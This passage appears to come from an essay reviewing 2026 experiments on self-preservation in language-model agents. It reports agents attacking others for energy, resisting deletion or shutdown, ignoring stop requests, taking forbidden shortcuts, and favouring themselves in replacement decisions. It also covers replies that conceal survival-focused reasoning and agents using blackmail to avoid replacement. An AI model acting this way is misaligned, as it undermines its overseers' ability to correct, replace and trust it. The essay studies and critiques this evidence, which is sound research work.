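In the earlier experiments, people could switch the agents off. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, instead put language models in a simulated world where agents die if they run out of energy. Moving uses two units of energy, staying still uses one, and an energy source provides 50. An agent can also share its energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contains these rules but no instruction to survive.

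In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50 per cent. None of the other five models attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, the attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

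Masumori and Ikegami take the fall in GPT-4o's attack rate as a sign of genuine survival instincts rather than strategic play. But the added sentence changed nothing about energy or death, so the fall is at least as good evidence that the model adapts its behaviour to the kind of story it seems to be in. Every rate is also a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

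In another experiment, the researchers told the agent to fetch treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison that would kill the agent "soon", four models complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. An agent might avoid the poison to protect itself, or because dying on the way would stop it from getting the treasure. The researchers could separate these explanations by guaranteeing that the poison would act only after the agent had reached the treasure. An agent whose only goal was the task should then cross.

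Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned ways of surviving from human text. This is plausible because the researchers told the agents in the prompt that they could "die" and "kill", and asked them at every step for their thoughts and feelings. They report similar results with milder words for attacking, but the prompt still describes a struggle for life.

### Making survival useless to the goal

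Some experiments vary what an agent would gain by protecting itself. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or keeping a machine running past its shutdown. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the agents took it in about 8 per cent of runs if it helped with the task and in fewer than 1 per cent if it did not.

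Blocking the official procedure raised the use of forbidden shortcuts from 4 to 37 runs in 210. Telling agents that their own existence was at stake lowered the rate by only half a percentage point. These results favour an instrumental explanation over imitation, although several of the tasks concern money or computing power rather than survival.

One version of Biyani and colleagues' tests resembles spoiling a rat's food. A message told the agent that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes, but did not tell it to stop. Even so, this version produced the fewest failures to stop on all three sets of tasks. In the developers' sessions the rate was 0.3 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for a plain order to stop. An agent acting from a fixed habit of finishing should have carried on as often as before. These agents mostly stopped when finishing no longer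 served a purpose, as we would expect if they were pursuing a goal.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, went further in separating an agent's own fate from its task. They tested 15 models in scenarios where a simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or give up access to a system. In the basic scenarios, agents protected themselves and cited their own fate in 10 per cent of runs, and protected themselves and cited the task in 12 per cent. When the agent faced restrictions instead of deletion, self-protection citing its own fate fell to 3 per cent, but self-protection citing the task did not change. When the prompt said that the work would continue without the agent, self-protection citing the task fell to about 6 per cent, and self-protection citing the agent's own fate did not change.

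Robert Hinde warned that different measures of one supposed drive often do not vary together. The measures of self-protection in language-model agents do not vary together either. The agents' behaviour seems to have at least two causes, one that responds to what will happen to the agent and another that responds to what will happen to its work.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that required the same decision. In one pair, agents protected themselves in 24 per cent of runs when a high score on a test would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. Doing badly on the test did not help with any task they had been given, so an assigned goal is a poor explanation of the difference. In another pair, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the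 memory also contained the only copy of a clinic's notes.

In a third pair, agents had to decide which services would survive a budget cut. They wrongly protected an ordinary tool in 64 per cent of runs and themselves in 51 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, but the result shows that agents which seem to be protecting themselves may be protecting anything that is about to disappear. Researchers at the University of California found that models also act to preserve other models. Two of their suggested explanations are that the models reproduce a human tendency to protect others and that they have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026).

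Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, told each model that it was a working system that a slightly better one might replace, and asked what the company should do. Then they gave it the same scores for the two systems but told it that it was the proposed replacement. They counted the scenarios in which the model favoured whichever system it was told it was. Thirteen of 23 models did this more than 40 per cent of the time, and rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4.

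This suggests role-play more than a wish to survive. The proposed replacement isn't running yet, so it has no operation to protect, and a model that simply argues for its assigned side would score highly. Migliarini and colleagues found that the models' answers differed most from a neutral judge's when the models played the working system, and took this as evidence of resistance to replacement. But the replacement always had the better average score, so even a biased advocate for it would often agree with a neutral judge.

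### How often it happens in 2026

The rates depend heavily on what researchers count and how much pressure they apply.

| Study | What counts | Overall rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, May 2026 | Taking a shortcut, sometimes to avoid a shutdown | 5.1% | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5) to 17.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Biyani and colleagues, October 2026 | Not stopping after a genuine request | 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the tasks | 0% for several models to 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |
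| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | Objecting to, delaying or preventing a decision against the agent | 26.4% | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 64% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in all three studies, but its results differ too much for a single number to describe its tendency to protect itself. It protected itself in 64 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' runs and took shortcuts in 16.7 per cent of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' runs. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, its rate of failing to stop was at most 1.1 per cent on every set of tasks.

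The self-preservation rate in *SurvAIval* is high partly because its basic scenarios combine eight kinds of pressure, and partly because it counts agents that protest and then comply. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which may be reasonable. Milder cases are a minority, though, since in 70 per cent of the runs counted as self-preservation, or about 18 per cent of all runs, the outcome the person wanted never happened.

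Biyani and colleagues found low rates for ordinary work with a clear and verifiable order, and GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on every set of tasks. The researchers' test begins when the request arrives, so it would not detect an agent that tried to prevent people from making the request. It also covers only goals given to the agents in their prompts, not any they may have acquired in training.

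### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is weak evidence of whether they deliberated about survival. The internal calculations a model carries out before producing each word may compare possible outcomes without the comparison appearing in the text. In Biyani and colleagues' tests on one set of programming tasks, about half of the responses that failed to stop gave no reason. In those cases, the models may have deliberated without writing it down, or may not have deliberated at all.

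A model that writes about survival may not have acted in order to survive. If the prompt includes a threat of deletion, a sensible summary of the situation will mention it, whether or not it affects the decision. The model may also have made its choice before writing the argument for it, as when people justify something they have already decided to do.

A model's replies to people can also differ from its private reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the cases of self-preservation where the private reasoning was mainly about the model's own survival, the reply disclosed this only about half of the time. The replies were therefore an incomplete account of the private reasoning, which may itself be an incomplete account of what caused the model's behaviour.

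An experimenter could learn more by removing the sentences about survival from the model's private reasoning and letting it continue. A change in the model's action would show that those sentences mattered. If the action stayed the same, they were probably commentary that didn't affect it, or the model had computed the same thing elsewhere.

On Migliarini and colleagues' role-reversal test, the small model Qwen3-8B favoured its own side in 85.6 per cent of scenarios without written reasoning and in 41.6 per cent with it. This is surprising because, if self-protection came from working out that survival is useful, more reasoning should have made it more common. The reasoning may have helped the model notice that the scores mattered more than its role. It may also have helped the model recognise that it was being tested. When the researchers told a larger Qwen model that it was being evaluated,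 the rate at which it favoured its own side fell from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent in the version that reasons and rose slightly in the version that does not.

### A drive, a default or a means

Masumori and Ikegami's agents come closest to having a drive in the psychologists' sense. The simulation tracks each agent's energy and includes the current level in every prompt, so the agent's policy receives it much as the battery robot's policy receives its charge. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stopped moving around once they had plenty of energy, as we would expect if a need had subsided, but those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. The energy level is part of the agent only if the agent includes its simulated body as well as the language model.

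The shutdown experiments provide less evidence of such a state. Agents resist more when they face deletion, but a sentence in a prompt could have that effect without anything building up inside the model. Researchers could test this better by threatening an agent, withdrawing the threat, and checking whether the agent stayed wary of unrelated dangers for a while, as flies stay away from their food after a shadow has passed. They would also have to find the state inside the model. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a related method, which alters a small model's internal activity to make it accept shutdown without changing its other answers, but cautions that a model's choice to keep running does not demonstrate a motive. The case for a drive would be much stronger if altering one internal variable changed how a model responded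 to deletion, retraining and the loss of its data.

Omohundro's default tendency is hard to assess because nobody has observed these models without training that could affect it. Their developers trained them to follow instructions, and trained some specifically not to resist shutdown. Training can also have the opposite effect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* cites work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. A fair test would give otherwise identical models many different goals, with and without training about shutdown, and compare how often they protected themselves.

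The evidence best supports self-protection as an instrumental goal that serves the task in hand. Agents take shortcuts much less often when these are useless, usually stop when someone cancels the task, and resist deletion far more when other people need what is in their memory. Heyes and Dickinson looked for the same sensitivity to consequences in rats. For the agents, however, the evidence comes from comparisons across many runs and several models, so it does not show that any particular agent had the goal. Serving the task also does not explain some cases. The coding agents still resisted deletion in 10 per cent of runs when their memory held nothing that the clinic needed, and most of Anthropic's agents used blackmail to avoid being replaced by a system with the same priorities.
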